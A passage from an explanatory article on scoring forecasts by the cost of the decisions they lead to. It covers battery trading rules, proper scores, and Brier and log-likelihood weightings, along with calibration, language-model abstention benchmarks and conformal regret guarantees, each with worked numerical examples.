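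4. Trade only if the market price satisfies both limits.

If the forecast is right and the two prices are independent, each order has an 80% chance of going through, so both go through with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A forecaster who exaggerates the uncertainty moves the buy limit up and the sell limit down. If each order then has a 90% chance, both go through with probability 0.81. The extra trades have higher purchase prices or lower sale prices, so the average profit per trade falls. Total profit still rises if the extra trades make enough money.

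Hirsch and Ziel simulated this with normally distributed prices. The table shows the calculated averages for two of their price settings, in euros per megawatt-hour and ignoring battery losses. The exaggerated forecast's standard deviation is 52% too large.

| Average price when buying and selling | True standard deviation | Forecast | Both orders go through | Profit per trade | Profit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
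| 50 and 100 | 10 | Honest | 64% | 57.0 | 36.5 |
| 50 and 100 | 10 | Exaggerated | 81% | 53.9 | 43.7 |
| 90 and 100 | 20 | Honest | 64% | 24.0 | 15.4 |
| 90 and 100 | 20 | Exaggerated | 81% | 17.8 | 14.4 |

In the first market, exaggerating the uncertainty raises profit by 20%. Almost any trade makes money there, and a battery that traded every day would earn 50. The limits block only profitable trades, so a forecaster gains by making them ineffective. In the second market, some of the extra trades lose money, and exaggeration doesn't raise profit. The rule can even reward understating the uncertainty there. With α = 0.1, an honest forecast earns 14.4, while one that understates the uncertainty enough to tighten both limits earns 15.4.

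The rule also performs badly when prices are correlated. Suppose the two prices in the first market always rise and fall together, so that the gap between them is exactly 50 every day and the trade carries no risk. The buying price still exceeds the buy limit on 20% of days, and the selling price falls below the sell limit on another 20%. The battery therefore trades on only 60% of days and earns an average of 30 a day, when trading every day would earn a certain 50.

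Hirsch and Ziel list seven earlier studies that used versions of this rule. Five months after their paper, *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage* (2026) again used quantile-based limits to compare general-purpose forecasting models with two models built for electricity prices. It also included a strategy that buys and sells at any price, which removes the effect of the limits.

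### Minimizing expected cost gives a proper score

The reward for exaggeration comes from the trading rule. It disappears if the trader chooses the action with the lowest expected cost under the forecast, where cost can mean negative profit. Write z_F for that action under forecast F, and score the forecast by the cost that follows, c(z_F, y). If the outcomes really follow the distribution G, then

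E_G[c(z_G, Y)] = min over z of E_G[c(z, Y)] ≤ E_G[c(z_F, Y)].

The left side is the average score of a forecaster who reports the truth, and the right side is the average score of one who reports anything else. No false report can have a lower average, so the score is proper. Regret is proper too, because the hindsight cost does not depend on the forecast. If the solver is imperfect but always gets within $5 of the lowest expected cost, a false report can gain at most $5 on average.

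The price limits in the battery rule do not minimize expected cost. In the market with average prices of 50 and 100, an honest forecast shows that trading every day earns 50 on average, while the limits reduce this to 36.5. A trader who used the forecast to maximize expected profit would trade every day, and an exaggerated forecast could not raise their average profit.

However, a proper score need not be strictly proper. Many wrong forecasts lead to the same action as the right one and therefore receive the same score. Hirsch and Ziel give the example of a battery that charges in one hour and discharges in another. Its owner needs to identify only the day's cheapest and most expensive hours, in the right order. A forecast can be badly wrong about the other 22 hours and still receive a perfect score. If the owner then buys a battery that takes four hours to charge, the same forecast can perform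 very poorly.

### Results from the German market

Hirsch and Ziel tested seven forecasting models on German prices from the end of 2018 to the end of 2023, with a simulated 10-megawatt-hour battery. The simplest model drew random days from the past, and another started from prices a week earlier. Two were standard regressions. The other three used a regression that also forecasts how uncertain each hour's price is, and differed only in how they linked the hours of a day. The continuous ranked probability score (lower is better) was 56.3 for the random-day model, 29.2 for the week-earlier model, about 13 for the standard regressions and 10.8 for the last three.

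With the quantile-based orders, the three best-scoring models earned the most and forecasts from random past days earned the least, whatever the value of α. Exaggeration therefore did not overturn the ranking on real data, and the evidence that it raises earnings comes from the proof and the simulations. Some differences in earnings were small, though. Using last week's prices as the forecast earned almost as much as one of the standard regressions, even though its forecast score was more than twice as high (lower is better).

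When the battery maximized expected profit, the same three models again came first. This test cannot distinguish them, because expected profit depends only on the average price in each hour and the models predict the same averages. The version that treated the hours as independent was clearly worse on a score that measures how prices in different hours move together.

The rankings changed when the battery was set to be risk-averse and maximize conditional value at risk, here the average profit on its worst days. At the two most cautious settings, one of the standard regressions earned the most. But at the most cautious setting, its profit fell below its limit on about a third of days, when it should have done so on only 10%. The best of the three leading models crossed its own limit on 16% to 19% of days, still too often but much closer to the target. The regression probably earned more because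 it understated the risk, which led to more aggressive trading despite the cautious setting.

Hirsch and Ziel conclude that total profit is not a suitable measure when the decision-maker is averse to risk. The proof explains why: the battery minimized one quantity and the researchers scored another. A matching score exists for this kind of caution. Let each forecast supply both an action z and a threshold t, chosen together to minimize the expected value of

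t + (1/β) × max(c(z, Y) − t, 0),

where β is the share of worst days that matter. This is the formula for conditional value at risk, written as an ordinary expected cost with t as part of the action. The proof therefore applies, and the average of this quantity over the test days is a proper score.

Hirsch and Ziel instead hold one model's trades fixed, have every model forecast the tail of the profit from those trades, and test whether any of them does significantly better than the model that chose the trades. If one does, there is less reason to trust the decision. The three leading models generally gave the best forecasts, including for trades that other models had chosen. This check covers only the hours in which the battery trades, so it can't reveal a better opportunity that the model missed.

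Hirsch and Ziel also found that the allowed actions affect the comparison. Many studies allow only one purchase and one sale a day. When the cautious battery could spread its trades over more hours, profits rose, most noticeably for the forecast that used random past days and the one that treated hours as independent. The simpler setup had understated the value of those two forecasts.

A company with one battery and no plans to change it can reasonably rank forecasts by how much the battery earns using them. If the equipment may change, the company also needs a strictly proper score, which in effect averages over many decisions. Hirsch and Ziel recommend reporting such a score together with a check on the decisions and the profits, and treating agreement among them as strong evidence.

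### Average cost under the min-max rule

The proof does not cover the robust decision, because that rule does not minimize expected cost. A forecaster can then lower its average cost by reporting the wrong set, as happened at the canteen when the interval shrank to a single number. Cooking 97 lunches has the lowest average cost there, and smaller sets bring the manager's choice down from 105 toward 97.

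One remedy is to score the limit that comes with each robust decision, which is its calculated worst-case cost. The last column below uses the formula from the battery example, with the limit as t and β = 0.2, so the score is the limit plus $5 for each dollar by which the actual cost exceeds it.

| Prediction set | Calculated worst-case cost | Average cost | Worst-case cost plus average penalty |
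|---|---|---|---|
| 85 to 115 | $270 | $244 | $284 |
| 95 to 105 | $225 | $240 | $317 |
| 100 only | $200 | $239 | $396 |

The single number has the lowest average cost, but it scores far worse than the alternatives once the penalty is added. The penalized score is also not proper for the min-max rule, because the rule does not minimize it. Here, though, it removes the reward for making the set too small.

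For someone who cares only about average cost, the small set is the better tool. This doesn't show that the model behind it describes uncertainty better, because average cost under a min-max rule ranks combinations of a set and a rule, and a different rule could reverse the order.

### When the outcomes are uncertain too

All of these calculations treat the recorded outcome as the truth. If it comes from an imperfect meter or a small number of trials, as it may, measured regret tends to be too high. Suppose two plans both have a true cost of 10, and each measurement is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The lower of the two measured costs averages 9.5, so each plan appears to have an average regret of 0.5 when its true regret is zero. Comparing two models avoids this bias, because both are measured against the same hindsight cost, which cancels in the paired difference.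 The bias remains when someone wants to guarantee that a model's regret is below a fixed amount.

*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) examined such guarantees for simulators and other automatic evaluators that stand in for real tests. A robotics laboratory, for example, may use simulated success rates to choose a robot's control program for each task. Regret is how far the chosen program's real success rate falls below that of the best program. Researchers usually validate a simulator by its correlation with real results, but simulators with similar correlations can differ greatly in regret. In one constructed example, two evaluators both had a correlation of about 0.954, but choosing programs with one lost 6.7 points of success rate and choosing with the other lost 20.

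Even a perfect simulator cannot give a tight guarantee if the real success rates are uncertain. Suppose one program succeeded in 8 of 10 real trials and another in 6 of 10. The 95% intervals for their true success rates run from 44% to 97% and from 26% to 88%. Choosing the first program could therefore give a success rate up to 88 − 44 = 44 points lower than choosing the second. With 40 and 30 successes in 50 trials each, the same calculation gives about 7 points.

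Viola applied this calculation to four published robot experiments. The table shows the smallest regret that anyone could guarantee by choosing the best program for each task, averaged over tasks. The last column shows how likely the program with the most successes would be to lose no more than 5 points if the laboratory repeated the trials and the published success rates were exactly right.

| Experiment | Real trials per program and task | Smallest regret that can be guaranteed | Chance of losing at most 5 points |
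|---|---|---|---|
| WorldGym | 10 | 20.9 points | 96.9% |
| SIMPLER, Google robot | 27 to 75 | 14.5 points | 90.9% |
| SIMPLER, WidowX robot | 24 | 21.7 points | 92.8% |
| AutoEval | 50 | 8.0 points | 99.7% |

None of the four experiments can guarantee a regret of 5 points or less. The last column shows that regret will probably be lower than the guaranteed maximum, which assumes that every chosen program is at the bottom of its interval and its strongest rival is at the top of its own.

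The evaluator's own scores can also be noisy. AutoEval's automatic scorer picked the best program on every task, so its published regret was zero. After allowing for chance in both the scores and the real trials, Viola could guarantee only that the regret was at most 29.7 points. Lowering that limit to 5 points would take about 1,000 trials per program and task, instead of 50, if the success rates stayed the same.

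More trials on the same tasks still provide little information about new ones. If tasks are drawn at random and there is no regret on any of them, Viola's bound requires 120 tasks to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that average regret on future tasks is at most 5 points. If the guaranteed regret on the tested tasks is 2 points instead of zero, the bound requires 333 tasks. The robot experiments that Viola analyzed in full had at most 17 tasks.

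## Scoring a model when the decision is unknown or there are many decisions

A weather service that publishes a chance of ice doesn't know what an icy road costs each town that reads the forecast. An unsalted road may cost one town $10,000 and another $2,000, so the two towns may be better off with different models. The evaluator can still measure decision cost by averaging it over many possible users. Several familiar scores are such averages, but they weight users differently.

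### The Brier score as an average of decision costs

Consider a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to salt the roads. Let F be the regret from a false alarm and M the regret from a missed event. The user's cost ratio is

c = F / (F + M).

(This c is a number, unlike the cost function c(z, y).) If salting costs $1,000 and prevents $10,000 of damage, F is $1,000 and M is $9,000, so c is 0.1. A user who trusts a forecast probability p should act when p > c, because the expected regret from acting, (1 − p)F, is then lower than the expected regret from not acting, pM.

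To compare users with different amounts at stake, divide each user's costs by F + M. A false alarm then costs c and a miss costs 1 − c. Now average the cost of one forecast over users, with every cost ratio between 0 and 1 equally common. If the event happens, the users who lose are those who did not act, whose c is above p:

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)²/2.

If it doesn't happen, the users who acted lose:

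∫₀ᵖ c dc = p²/2.

Both results are half the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome written as 1 or 0. The average of that squared difference over all cases is the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts. The Brier score is therefore twice the average decision cost when every cost ratio has equal weight.

Suppose ten towns with cost ratios of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 all receive a forecast of a 30% chance of ice. The three towns with the lowest ratios salt their roads. If ice forms, the other seven have regrets of 0.65, 0.55 and so on down to 0.05. These total 2.45, or 0.245 per town across all ten, which matches the formula's 0.7²/2 = 0.245. If no ice forms, the three towns that salted have a total regret of 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.45, or 0.045 per town across all ten, which matches 0.3²/2 = 0.045.

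Dividing by F + M gives a city with millions at stake the same weight as a village with the same cost ratio. An evaluator who wants the total cost in dollars has to give the city more weight.

### Which users log-likelihood and accuracy favor

Log-likelihood and accuracy are also weighted averages of these costs. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) lists the weights, which statisticians had derived earlier.

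| Score | Weight on cost ratio c | At c = 0.5 | At c = 0.1 | At c = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Log-likelihood | 1/(c(1 − c)) | 4 | 11 | 101 |
| Accuracy | Everything on c = 0.5 | All | 0 | 0 |

With the log-likelihood weight, the factor 1 − c cancels when the event happens, and the weighted cost is ∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −ln p, the usual logarithmic penalty.

Log-likelihood gives heavy weight to users for whom one kind of mistake costs almost nothing compared with the other. If a forecaster gives an event a 0.1% chance and it happens, the logarithmic penalty is 6.9. Users with cost ratios below 0.1 account for two-thirds of that penalty, but only 19% of the Brier penalty.

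Schneider and colleagues call the log-likelihood weight pathological because it emphasizes extreme cost ratios, and users with those ratios can often do well by always acting or never acting. Whether they can depends on how common the event is. If ice forms on one night in a thousand, a town with a cost ratio of 0.001 faces a close decision every night and has a lot to gain from a good forecast.

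Accuracy is the fraction of cases a model gets right when any probability above 50% means "yes". It is a suitable measure only for users who consider a miss and a false alarm equally bad, which excludes a doctor who thinks missing a disease is ten times as bad as treating a healthy patient.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that shows how much the choice matters. An event happens half the time. A cautious forecaster always says 50%, while a bold one always says 0% or 100% and is right 80% of the time.

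| Score (lower is better) | Cautious forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wrong classifications | 50% | 20% |
| Brier score | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Logarithmic penalty | 0.69 | Infinite |

Now suppose a gambler must bet on each event. A bet that it will happen wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet that it won't wins 0.1 or loses 0.9. A gambler who follows the cautious forecaster always bets that the event will happen and wins 0.4 per round on average. A gambler who follows the bold forecaster wins only 0.3, even though the bold forecaster has the better Brier score.

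In normalized costs, following the bold forecaster costs users 0.1 on average, whatever their cost ratio c. Following the cautious one costs 0.5c for users with c below 0.5, and 0.5(1 − c) for the rest. The bold forecaster is therefore better only for users with cost ratios between 0.2 and 0.8, which excludes the gambler, whose ratio is 0.1.

Plotting average cost against the cost ratio shows such a crossover. Schneider and colleagues note that statisticians call this plot a Murphy diagram. If one model's curve is lower everywhere, that model ranks first under any weights. If the curves cross, the evaluator has to decide which users matter more.

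### When a score ranks models by their cost to users

Schneider and colleagues call a score decision-aligned if it always ranks models in the same order as some weighted average of their users' costs, including ties. Let θ stand for whatever varies between users, such as the cost ratio. There must be one set of weights w(θ) and, for each possible list of outcomes, a strictly increasing function h such that

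h(score) = ∫ cost(θ) × w(θ) dθ

for every list of forecasts. Here a lower score is better, and cost(θ) is the average cost to user θ over all cases. The function h can stretch or squeeze the scale but can't change the order. The weights may add up to infinity, as they do for log-likelihood, as long as the weighted cost is finite.

Expected calibration error fails this test. To compute it, an evaluator groups similar forecasts, finds the gap between the average forecast and the actual frequency of the event in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A user's total cost is often a sum over separate cases, so changing Monday's forecast raises or lowers the total by an amount that doesn't depend on the forecasts for other days. The change in calibration error can depend on them, because the forecasts in each group are averaged together before the gap is measured.

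Suppose it rains on one of four days, and all four forecasts fall in the 20% to 30% group. A forecaster considers changing Monday's forecast from 22% to 28%.

| Forecast on the other three days | Calibration error with 22% on Monday | Calibration error with 28% on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 0 | 1.5 points |
| 24% | 1.5 points | 0 |

The same change makes calibration worse in the first row and better in the second, but it has the same effect on Monday's decisions in both. No weighting of users can therefore reproduce the ranking by calibration error. The rankings by calibration error and by cost can't always agree, though the two measures can still be related.

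Some decisions require comparing cases, as when a lender funds the ten most promising of a thousand applications. Schneider and colleagues prove that none of the standard scores they examined, including the Brier score and log-likelihood, is decision-aligned for these decisions. For example, lowering all of a model's probabilities without reordering the applications changes its Brier score but not which ten the lender funds.

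They also studied forecasts of a number, where the user either accepts the prediction and incurs its squared error or abstains and incurs a fixed penalty. The user abstains when the forecast's stated variance is greater than the penalty. Mean squared error ignores the stated variance, so it can't show whether a model abstains on the right cases. Log-likelihood is decision-aligned only if one excludes penalties and variances close to zero. Even then, it weights each penalty in proportion to one over its square, which favors users whose penalty for abstaining is very small.

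### Choosing the weights openly

Schneider and colleagues propose prior-weighted utility, in which the evaluator chooses a type of decision and a plausible distribution of users, then averages the decision cost over those users. Any such average is a proper score because each user's decision cost is itself a proper score.

For yes-or-no decisions, they weight the cost ratio c by 110c(1 − c)⁹, a Beta distribution that peaks at c = 0.1. For the median user, a miss costs 5.8 times as much as a false alarm, and 90% of the weight is on users for whom a miss costs between 1.7 and 29 times as much. With this weighting, the average cost is about 0.083 for the cautious forecaster and 0.100 for the bold one, so the cautious forecaster ranks first, which reverses the Brier score's ranking.

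Other types of decision need their own weights. For choosing the best cases from a list, Schneider and colleagues put most weight on users who select about 1% of the cases. For decisions that allow abstaining at a penalty, they use penalties of around 10% of the variance in the data.

These weights are judgments, and someone could choose them to favor one model. Schneider and colleagues recommend basing the distribution on expert knowledge, checking that its low, middle and high values describe real users, and repeating the comparison with different weights. They advise against tuning the weights on data, since that could select the ones that make one model look best. They also suggest reporting scores for at least two types of decision alongside the standard scores.

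Learning the weights makes more sense when the evaluator knows the decision but computing its loss takes a lot of computation. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) trains a neural network to find weights that make a proper score follow a known decision loss.

### How well the new scores predicted actual costs

Schneider and colleagues trained ten models, from logistic regression to ensembles of neural networks, on five datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. On each of 100 resampled test sets, they ranked the models by each score and by their actual cost to users drawn from the Beta distribution. They compared each score's ranking with the cost ranking using Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Without ties, a τ of 0.8 means the rankings agree on 90% of pairs. The table shows the median τ.

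| Dataset | Log-likelihood | Brier score | Accuracy | Calibration error | Prior-weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Ionosphere radar | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| Mushrooms | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Sonar | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The new score did best on every dataset, but not by much. Its average τ of 0.71 corresponds to agreement on about 85% of pairs, compared with about 80% for log-likelihood and 79% for the Brier score. Log-likelihood did well despite its extreme weights.

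The comparison also favored the new score because the test users' cost ratios came from the same distribution as its weights. To see how much this mattered, the researchers moved the peak of the users' cost ratios from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 without changing the score. Agreement fell slightly at 0.5 and 0.9, but the new score remained among the best.

The standard scores did much worse when users could abstain from a numerical prediction for a penalty. On a wine-quality dataset, the median τ was 0.66 for the matching new score and −0.48 for log-likelihood, meaning that log-likelihood put about three-quarters of model pairs in the wrong order. When the task was to choose the top few cases, ranking models was hard with every score. On three of the five yes-or-no datasets, even the matching new score had a median τ between −0.11 and 0.24. Schneider and colleagues suggest that picking the top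 1% may be so easy on many datasets that all the models succeed, leaving little difference between them to rank.

In a more realistic test, the researchers simulated bids by a Belgian wind farm. At noon each day, the operator offers an amount of electricity for every hour of the next day. If the wind farm produces more or less than promised, the operator settles the difference at a separate balancing price. The bidding rule uses the mean and variance of the wind forecast, and the operator can decline to bid when the forecast is too uncertain.

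The researchers trained ten models on data from June to November 2024 and tested them on December. They drew 100 resamples of the month's 31 days and compared each score's ranking of the models with the ranking by total payoff.

| Score | Median τ | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| New score for paying to abstain | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| New score for choosing top cases | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |
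| Mean squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Log-likelihood | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Expected calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |

A τ of 0.16 means agreement on only 58% of pairs, not much better than the 50% expected by chance. Schneider and colleagues describe the new scores' agreement with payoff as stable and positive, but both ranges include zero. The ranges for log-likelihood and calibration error also include zero, so the test doesn't establish that those two are misleading either. The test covers one month at one wind farm, and the payoff depends on electricity prices as well as the quality of the wind forecast.

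The new scores did better in two lending tests, where the amounts at stake differed between customers. For approving credit, the score for yes-or-no decisions agreed most closely with the lender's results, although its weights did not match the cost ratios in one of the two datasets. For choosing loans within a fixed budget, the score for top cases came second.

### Guaranteeing that no user does badly

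An average over users can hide large losses for some of them, as it did for the gambler. Kleinberg and colleagues instead measure how badly a model serves its worst-off user. For each possible user with utilities between −1 and 1, they compare decisions based on the model's forecasts with decisions based on a constant forecast equal to the event's overall frequency. The U-calibration error is the most that any user loses by following the model instead of the constant forecast. They call this loss regret, although it is measured against a constant forecast rather than the hindsight optimum.

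Each user's regret is provably at most four times the calibration error, so no user of a perfectly calibrated model would do better with the constant forecast. Doing as well as the constant forecast on a single bounded proper score doesn't guarantee this, whichever score is used.

Low calibration error is sufficient for low regret but not necessary. Suppose an event happens half the time, and a model's forecasts are all very close to 50% but no two are identical. The observed frequency for each forecast value is then either 0% or 100%, so the calibration error without grouping is about 0.5. But if each forecast is on the correct side of 50%, no user does worse by acting on these forecasts than by acting on a constant 50%.

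*Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) scores a model by the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 could gain from recalibrating its forecasts. Recalibrating replaces each forecast with how often the event actually occurred when the model gave that forecast.

In their example, a model forecasts a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the other half. It rains on 20% of the first group and 80% of the second, so the calibration error is 0.2. A person who takes an umbrella whenever the chance is at least 50% would make the same decisions with the corrected forecasts, and so loses nothing. Someone with a cost ratio just below 0.4 wrongly takes an umbrella on the 40% days, which raises their expected loss by nearly 0.2 on those days, or nearly 0.1 averaged over all days. Only errors that move a forecast across a user's threshold can change that user's decision,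 so the harm to any one user is often much smaller than the calibration error suggests.

These measures can help an evaluator decide whether a model is safe to publish, but they rank models poorly. A constant forecast equal to the overall frequency has no error on either measure, although it doesn't distinguish one day from another. In the umbrella example, this forecast would be 50% and would lead to the wrong choice on half the days, while the miscalibrated model would lead to the wrong choice on 20% of them.

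Schneider and colleagues object that such guarantees hold only up to a tolerance, which may be larger than the difference between two models. Hu and Wu prove that the largest gain from recalibration is at most twice the calibration error. If two models each have a calibration error of 0.02, any user would gain at most 0.04 per case from recalibrating either one. This doesn't show which model is better for a user whose costs under the two models differ by 0.01. The limit on regret can be even looser. The bold forecaster has a calibration error of 0.2, so the limit is 0.8 per round, but the gambler loses only 0.1.

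### When a language model should answer

People who use language models also differ in how much harm a wrong answer would cause. A student checking a fact for a quiz may accept a guess that would be dangerous for a doctor to rely on. *BAS* (Behavioral Alignment Score; Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) scores a model's stated confidence by averaging over such users.

Each user has a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses t/(1 − t), and abstaining earns 0. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points. With these payoffs, answering is worthwhile if the chance of being right is at least t. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) describes a proposal by Kalai and colleagues to state this penalty in language-model tests, so that a model doesn't gain by guessing.

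Wu and colleagues assume that each user receives the answer only if the model's stated confidence, s, is at least t. Averaging over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives

score for a correct answer = s

score for a wrong answer = ∫₀ˢ −t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).

A wrong answer scores −0.19 at 50% confidence, −1.40 at 90% and −3.62 at 99%. A model that always reports zero confidence scores 0.

This score weights every threshold equally, but it differs from the Brier score because the two use different units. Wu and colleagues fix the reward for a correct answer at 1, so the total at stake grows with the threshold. In the normalized costs behind the Brier score, this is equivalent to weighting each threshold c by 1/(1 − c), which gives more weight to users who face large penalties for wrong answers.

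*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scales the same choice differently. At a threshold of 85%, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a wrong one loses 0.85. Averaging these scores over all thresholds would give half the model's accuracy minus half its Brier score, and no wrong answer could score below −0.5. So "equal weight for all users" has a clear meaning only after the evaluator has chosen the units.

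Wu and colleagues tested 12 models on short factual questions, medical exam questions and competition mathematics. On the factual questions, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium were each right about 20% of the time, with calibration errors of 68.1% and 68.8%. But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral scored −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers with almost complete confidence.

All 12 models scored below zero on the factual questions, so these users would, on average, have been better off without the models' answers. All 12 scored above zero on the medical questions.

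The confidence a model reports also depends on how the researchers ask for it. When they asked Llama for three possible answers with a probability for each, its score on the factual questions rose from −2.97 to −0.25. Recalibrating its original confidence on held-out questions raised the score to 0.02 and cut the calibration error to 1.5%. But a model that was right 19% of the time and gave every answer 19% confidence would also score 0.02, so although recalibration prevented most of the harm, the corrected confidence still did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

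In *UtilityBench*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 mostly newer models on 15,000 questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer by question. To set the penalties, they had language models compare questions four at a time and pick those where a wrong answer would do the most and the least harm. A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, and a needless refusal loses 2.

| Model | Correct on answerable questions | Refused when it should | Utility score, from 0 to 1 |
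|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 79.6% | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.0% | 62.4% | 0.730 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 61.7% | 91.9% | 0.823 |

GPT-5.6 Sol answered far more questions correctly than GPT-5 but had a slightly lower utility score, because it also answered more questions that it should have refused. The test favors cautious models because half of its questions should be refused, so the ranking could change for users who mostly ask answerable questions.

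This comparison used the models' own choices to answer or refuse, whereas Wu and colleagues applied the thresholds to the models' stated confidence. A model may not apply such a threshold well on its own. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) raised the stated penalty for wrong answers and found that models kept answering hard questions even when the likely loss far outweighed the possible gain. An evaluator therefore needs to specify whether the model, the user or separate software decides when to abstain, and test that arrangement.

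## Guaranteeing a limit on cost or regret instead of coverage

Average cost and regret summarize how past decisions turned out, but a decision-maker may also want a limit on the cost of the next decision. The highest cost among the outcomes in a prediction set provides such a limit, but it can be far higher than necessary. Applying the conformal method directly to cost or regret often gives a lower limit with the same guarantee.

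### Calibrating regret directly

The simplest version is split conformal prediction with regret as the score. The evaluator fixes the model and the decision rule, computes the regret on each calibration case and takes the usual conformal quantile. The regret in the next exchangeable case is then at most that quantile with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose the canteen manager always cooks the forecast number of lunches. Demand exceeded the forecast by 3, 7, 12, 15 and 21 lunches on five of the ten calibration days and fell below it on the other five. Each missing lunch costs a net $4 and each surplus lunch costs $5, so the ten regrets are $10, $12, $20, $25, $28, $40, $48, $50, $60 and $84. For an 80% guarantee, the manager uses the ninth-smallest regret, $60, as the limit.

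The prediction interval gives a higher limit. With a forecast of 100 and an interval from 85 to 115, cooking 100 lunches could leave 15 extra, for a worst-case regret of $75. The interval extends equally far in both directions, although the three largest errors were all shortages, which cost less per lunch.

The $60 limit comes from actual outcomes, so a model whose sets are too small does not lower it. But the limit is the same every day. It also applies only to the action the manager already planned, so it doesn't show whether another action would be safer.

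### Forecast errors that change the best choice

Zhao and colleagues address both problems in *Beyond Prediction Residuals*, for decisions with linear costs. They begin with the weak link between forecast error and regret. For example, the firm chooses plan 1 because the model forecasts a cost of 10 for plan 1 and 12 for plan 2. If plan 2 turns out to cost 50, the forecast is off by 38, but the regret is zero because plan 1 is still the right choice. If both plans cost 20 more than forecast, the regret is again zero because plan 1 is still cheaper. If plan 1 costs 15 and plan 2 costs 12 as forecast, the error is only 5, but the firm should have chosen plan 2 and its regret is 3.

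A set based on the size of forecast errors has to be large enough to contain big errors that never affect the decision. If the set is a ball, it extends equally far in the directions that do affect the decision.

An obvious alternative is the set of all outcomes for which the planned action has low regret. For plan 1 and a limit of 1, this set contains every pair of costs in which plan 1 costs at most 1 more than plan 2, including the pair in which plan 1 costs 10 and plan 2 costs a million. Over this set, the worst-case regret is 1 for plan 1 but infinite for plan 2 and for any split that gives plan 2 even 1% of the job. The comparison therefore always favors plan 1, however close the two forecasts were. Zhao and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in any linear problem with more than one possible action, unless someone supplies separate bounds on the costs.

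### The SPO+ score and its certificate

Their solution is to calibrate a slightly larger quantity, the SPO+ score, which Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced for training models. Write y for the true costs, ŷ for the forecast costs, and z\*(y) for the hindsight optimum. Then

SPO+ score = max over z of (y − 2ŷ)·z − (y − 2ŷ)·z\*(y).

The score is never lower than the regret of the action that the forecast recommends. It also rises when an alternative turns out much worse than forecast, which keeps the set from including outcomes like the million-dollar plan. For the firm's five possible outcomes, the values are:

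| True cost of plan 1 | True cost of plan 2 | Probability | Regret of plan 1 | SPO+ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 11 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 13 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 12 | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| 13 | 12 | 5% | 1 | 5 |

Let η be the conformal quantile of these scores. With plenty of calibration data and a 98% target, η is 5. The set then contains every pair of costs in which plan 2 costs between 1 less and 9 more than plan 1. The worst-case regret is 1 for plan 1 and 9 for plan 2, so the firm can now compare them.

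There is also a shortcut that avoids working out the set. Let Γ be the gap between the forecast costs of the best action and its closest rival, here 2. If a rival turns out to be best, the SPO+ score is at least the regret plus twice the rival's forecast gap. So whenever the score is at most η, the regret is at most

(η − 2Γ)₊ = max(η − 2Γ, 0).

For the firm this gives 5 − 4 = 1, which is exactly the most that plan 1 can lose. With a 94% target, η would be 1 and the certificate would be zero, so plan 1 would be the best choice for every outcome in the set. The certificate also varies with the forecasts. If η is 5, forecasts of 10 and 15 give zero, and forecasts of 10 and 10.5 give 4.

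If the firm can split the job, it can lower its worst-case regret further. Giving 10% of the job to plan 2 reduces the worst case from 1 to 0.9. But the firm then pays for part of the more expensive plan almost every time, so its average regret rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

### What regret sets achieved in tests

The same trade-off appeared when Zhao and colleagues simulated a buyer with a fixed budget choosing among 20 items of known price and uncertain value. The buyer could buy fractions of an item. They calibrated on 2,000 cases with α = 10% and tested on 500. One version of their method allows any mix of items, while another allows only corner solutions, in which the buyer takes each item whole or not at all, with at most one exception.

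| Decision | Average regret | 95% quantile of regret | Average regret in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the forecast | 7.6 | 38.7 | 60.6 |
| Regret set, corner solutions | 7.8 | 39.0 | 61.8 |
| Regret set, any mix | 11.1 | 35.1 | 52.6 |
| Box-shaped set, lowest worst-case cost | 8.8 | 40.7 | 64.4 |
| Ball-shaped set, lowest worst-case cost | 20.0 | 57.1 | 77.0 |

Allowing any mix lowered the 95% quantile by 9.1% and the average of the worst 5% by 13.1%, but raised average regret by 46%. In the other 95% of cases, average regret rose from 4.8 to 8.9. The corner version changed only one decision in ten and did slightly worse than the plain forecast on all three measures. The worst 5% is only 25 cases from one split of the data, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

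The box and ball methods in the table minimize worst-case cost, which puts them at a disadvantage when they are compared on regret. When the researchers changed them to minimize worst-case regret instead, both did worse on all three measures.

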